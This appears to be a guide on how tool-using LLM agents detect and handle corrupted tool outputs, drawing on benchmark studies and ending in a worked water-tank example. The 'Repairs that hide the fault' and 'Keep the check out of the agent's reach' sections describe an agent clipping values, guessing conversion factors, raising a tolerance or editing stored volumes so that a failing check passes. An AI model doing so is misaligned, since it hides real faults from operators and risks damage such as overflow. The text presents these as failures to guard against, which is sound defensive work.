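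Wrong inputs do a lot of damage. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) ran seven models twice on each of a set of simulated weather, calendar and medical tasks from the AgentProp-Bench benchmark. In one of the two runs, software changed an argument of the first tool call after the model wrote it, for example from London to Manchester.

The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where all of the altered run's tool calls executed without format errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The tool had returned a correct result for a different question, so a range check on Manchester's temperature would pass.

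The change to the call's arguments turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones. In 157 of those, the tool never ran with the right argument, even though a repeated call would have gone through unaltered. In 152 of the 157, the model had supplied the right arguments, so comparing them with the ones the tool executed would have revealed the change.

### Rejecting a bad result is only half the job

An earlier version of Gurram's paper reported that models good at rejecting bad input weren't especially good at recovering from it. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite that result, but Gurram has since withdrawn it. The rejection score mostly measured whether a model called a tool at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of the planted errors because it rarely ran a tool whose input could be corrupted.

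A filter that Zhang and colleagues built provides better evidence for the weak link. It took two samples of each search result and passed the result on only if the samples were similar; otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter never let a corrupted result through, even when 70% of the samples were corrupted. Yet the model's score rose by only 5.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 4.8.

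The filter also discarded many good samples because the other sample in the pair was corrupted. If 30% of samples are corrupted independently, both samples in a pair are clean 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which is close to the 51% of results the filter passed at that rate.

The larger problem was how the agent could still answer after the filter rejected an output. At 70% corruption, the filter raised success by 27 points on the 73 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer from memory and lowered it by 1 point on the other 227. The pattern didn't fully meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but it makes sense because no model can remember how much water is in a tank today. An agent that rejects a sensor reading therefore needs another source.

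### Retry, then look elsewhere

Agents retry too little as well as too much. In a comparison by Woo and colleagues, five of the six open models repeated the call at most 37% of the time after a temporary error. Kraishan found that agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault in up to 22.2% of trials. It therefore makes sense for the software to set the number of retries. Two extra readings seem reasonable for a sensor, and no retries for a calculation that always gives the same output.

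An agent shouldn't retry a tool until its output passes. Suppose a broken sensor returns random values, each with a 5% chance of passing the check. After 20 readings, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent should keep all its readings and treat a lone pass among many failures as another failure.

An independent source must not share the error. Two tools may repeat the same error because they read the same sensor, just as the crew of Flight 143 repeated theirs by using pounds per litre in every recheck. The Outcome Monitors experiments found that a list of alternative tools helps agents consult another source, but whoever writes the list should note where each tool gets its data.

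If the sources still disagree, the agent should stop. Stopping is useful only if the check picks out wrong results. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped the agent after two tool errors, or if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor stopped 186 of 475 tasks. The model got 100 of those 186 wrong when run without the monitor, fewer than the roughly 130 expected if 186 tasks had been stopped at random. This was partly because the monitor counted list numbering and parts of dates as numbers in the answer.

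A request for help also has to reach somebody. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, a quiet-hours filter blocked even the emergency channel. Alerts about the system's message gateway now bypass the gateway.

### When the next action can't be undone

Opening a valve, sending a payment or releasing a parachute calls for a stricter version of the same steps.

| Step | If the action can be undone | If it can't |
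|---|---|---|
| Withhold the value | Other work can continue | Hold the action too, and put the equipment in a safe state |
| Test for a unit or input mistake | A documented unit is enough to convert | A second source must support the converted value |
| Retry | Repeat the call | Repeat readings only |
| Independent source | Consult one if the retry fails | Always required, and "test not possible" counts as a failure |
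| Ask a person | Last resort | Before the action |

A timeout doesn't show that an action failed, so the agent should look up the account's state before retrying. Woo and colleagues point out that a payment may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost, in which case a retry would pay twice. Churchill would also limit what the agent can do alone. If the accounting agent had only proposed corrections for a person or a second check to apply, its loop would have wasted money without changing live transactions.

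Waiting after a failed check isn't always safe. The Hakuto-R lander was using up fuel while its two altitude values differed, so designers of such systems have to choose the safest action before launch.

### Repairs that hide the fault

Suppose the level tool returns 2.6 m³ for the 2.0 m³ tank, and the software clips the value to 2.0, which passes the range check. The original reading must be wrong because it exceeds the tank's capacity, but that doesn't mean the tank is full. It may hold 1.5 m³. Anyone who reads the log later will see a full tank and no sign of a broken tool.

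Guessing a conversion factor is worse, because it can satisfy the balance check as well. If the agent may choose any factor, it can divide the expected value by the reported one and get a residual of zero every time, so the check can never fail.

Even if the agent tries only real units, a wrong reading can match one by accident. Suppose the agent expects 1.50 m³, accepts 1.46 to 1.54 m³, and tries 40 volume units whose conversion factors are spread evenly over six powers of ten. The accepted range covers about 0.023 of a power of ten, so a reading that is wrong for some unrelated reason has roughly a 15% chance (40 × 0.023 ÷ 6) of matching one of the units.

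A correct reading can also match the expected value by accident when the agent tries a different unit. Suppose somebody left a second valve open and the tank really holds 1.96 m³. The agent expects 1.50 m³, tries treating the 1.96 as cubic yards, gets 1.50 m³ and concludes that it has found the problem. If it then pumps in another 0.45 m³, the tank overflows.

If the error matches a unit conversion factor, the agent has good reason to check whether the tool uses the corresponding unit. It should convert the value only when the tool's documentation or another source confirms the unit, and it should keep the original number in the log.

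### Keep the check out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the check can finish its task even more easily by raising the tolerance from 0.04 to 0.5 m³, which lets the 1.96 pass.

An agent can also disable something important by accident. Wu's assistant once wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a harmless-sounding name for what was actually a control file. Any text in it made the assistant answer messages with a code word that the gateway then deleted, so the user got no replies for 13 hours. Wu now blocks the models from writing to control files.

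The same protection should cover the limits, the tolerances, the conversion table and the stored measurements. If an agent can't change the tolerance but can change the tank's starting volume from 0.5 to 0.96 m³, it can still make the balance close. If a limit is out of date, the agent can propose a new one and a person can decide whether to adopt it.

Developers also need to test the check by deliberately giving it a bad value. Wu did this with a new check, which failed to react. It turned out that 67 checks had been passing for months without running any code. For the tank, a reading of 2.6 m³ would be a suitable test.

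### One failed reading, from check to report

An operator measured 0.5 m³ of water in the 2.0 m³ tank by hand, and the pump has since added 1.0 m³. The user now wants another 0.45 m³. Before starting the pump, the agent checks the level, and the tool returns 1.96 m³. This reading passes the dimension and range checks but fails the balance check, because the two earlier amounts total only 1.5 m³.

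1. The software withholds the reading and keeps the pump off. If 1.96 is right, the tank has room for only 0.04 m³.
2. It records an expected volume of 1.50 m³, a reported volume of 1.96, a residual of 0.46 and a tolerance of 0.04, along with the call and the time.
3. The tank identifier matches the request. The ratio 1.96 ÷ 1.50 is 1.307, and a cubic metre is 1.308 cubic yards, so a unit mistake would fit. An unrecorded inflow of 0.46 m³ would fit too. The software notes both and converts nothing.
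4. Two more readings also return 1.96, which makes a passing glitch unlikely.
5. A separate pressure gauge shows a depth of 1.88 m. The tank holds 0.8 m³ per metre of depth, which gives 1.50 m³ and agrees with the pump records. Had the gauge shown 2.45 m, the level tool would probably have been right and the pump records wrong.
6. Cubic yards are now the likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. The plan would leave only 0.05 m³ of room, and an overflow can't be undone, so the agent asks the operator.

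Its report could read:

> The pump is off, and I have not added the 0.45 m³. The level tool has shown 1.96 m³ in tank T-1 three times in a row, but the pump records and the pressure gauge both point to 1.50 m³. The tool may be reporting cubic yards, but I have not confirmed this or changed any reading. Could you check the tool's unit setting? If you can't, draining 0.5 m³ would show which unit it uses, because the reading should then be about 1.31 for cubic yards or 1.46 for cubic metres. May I continue once you have confirmed the volume?
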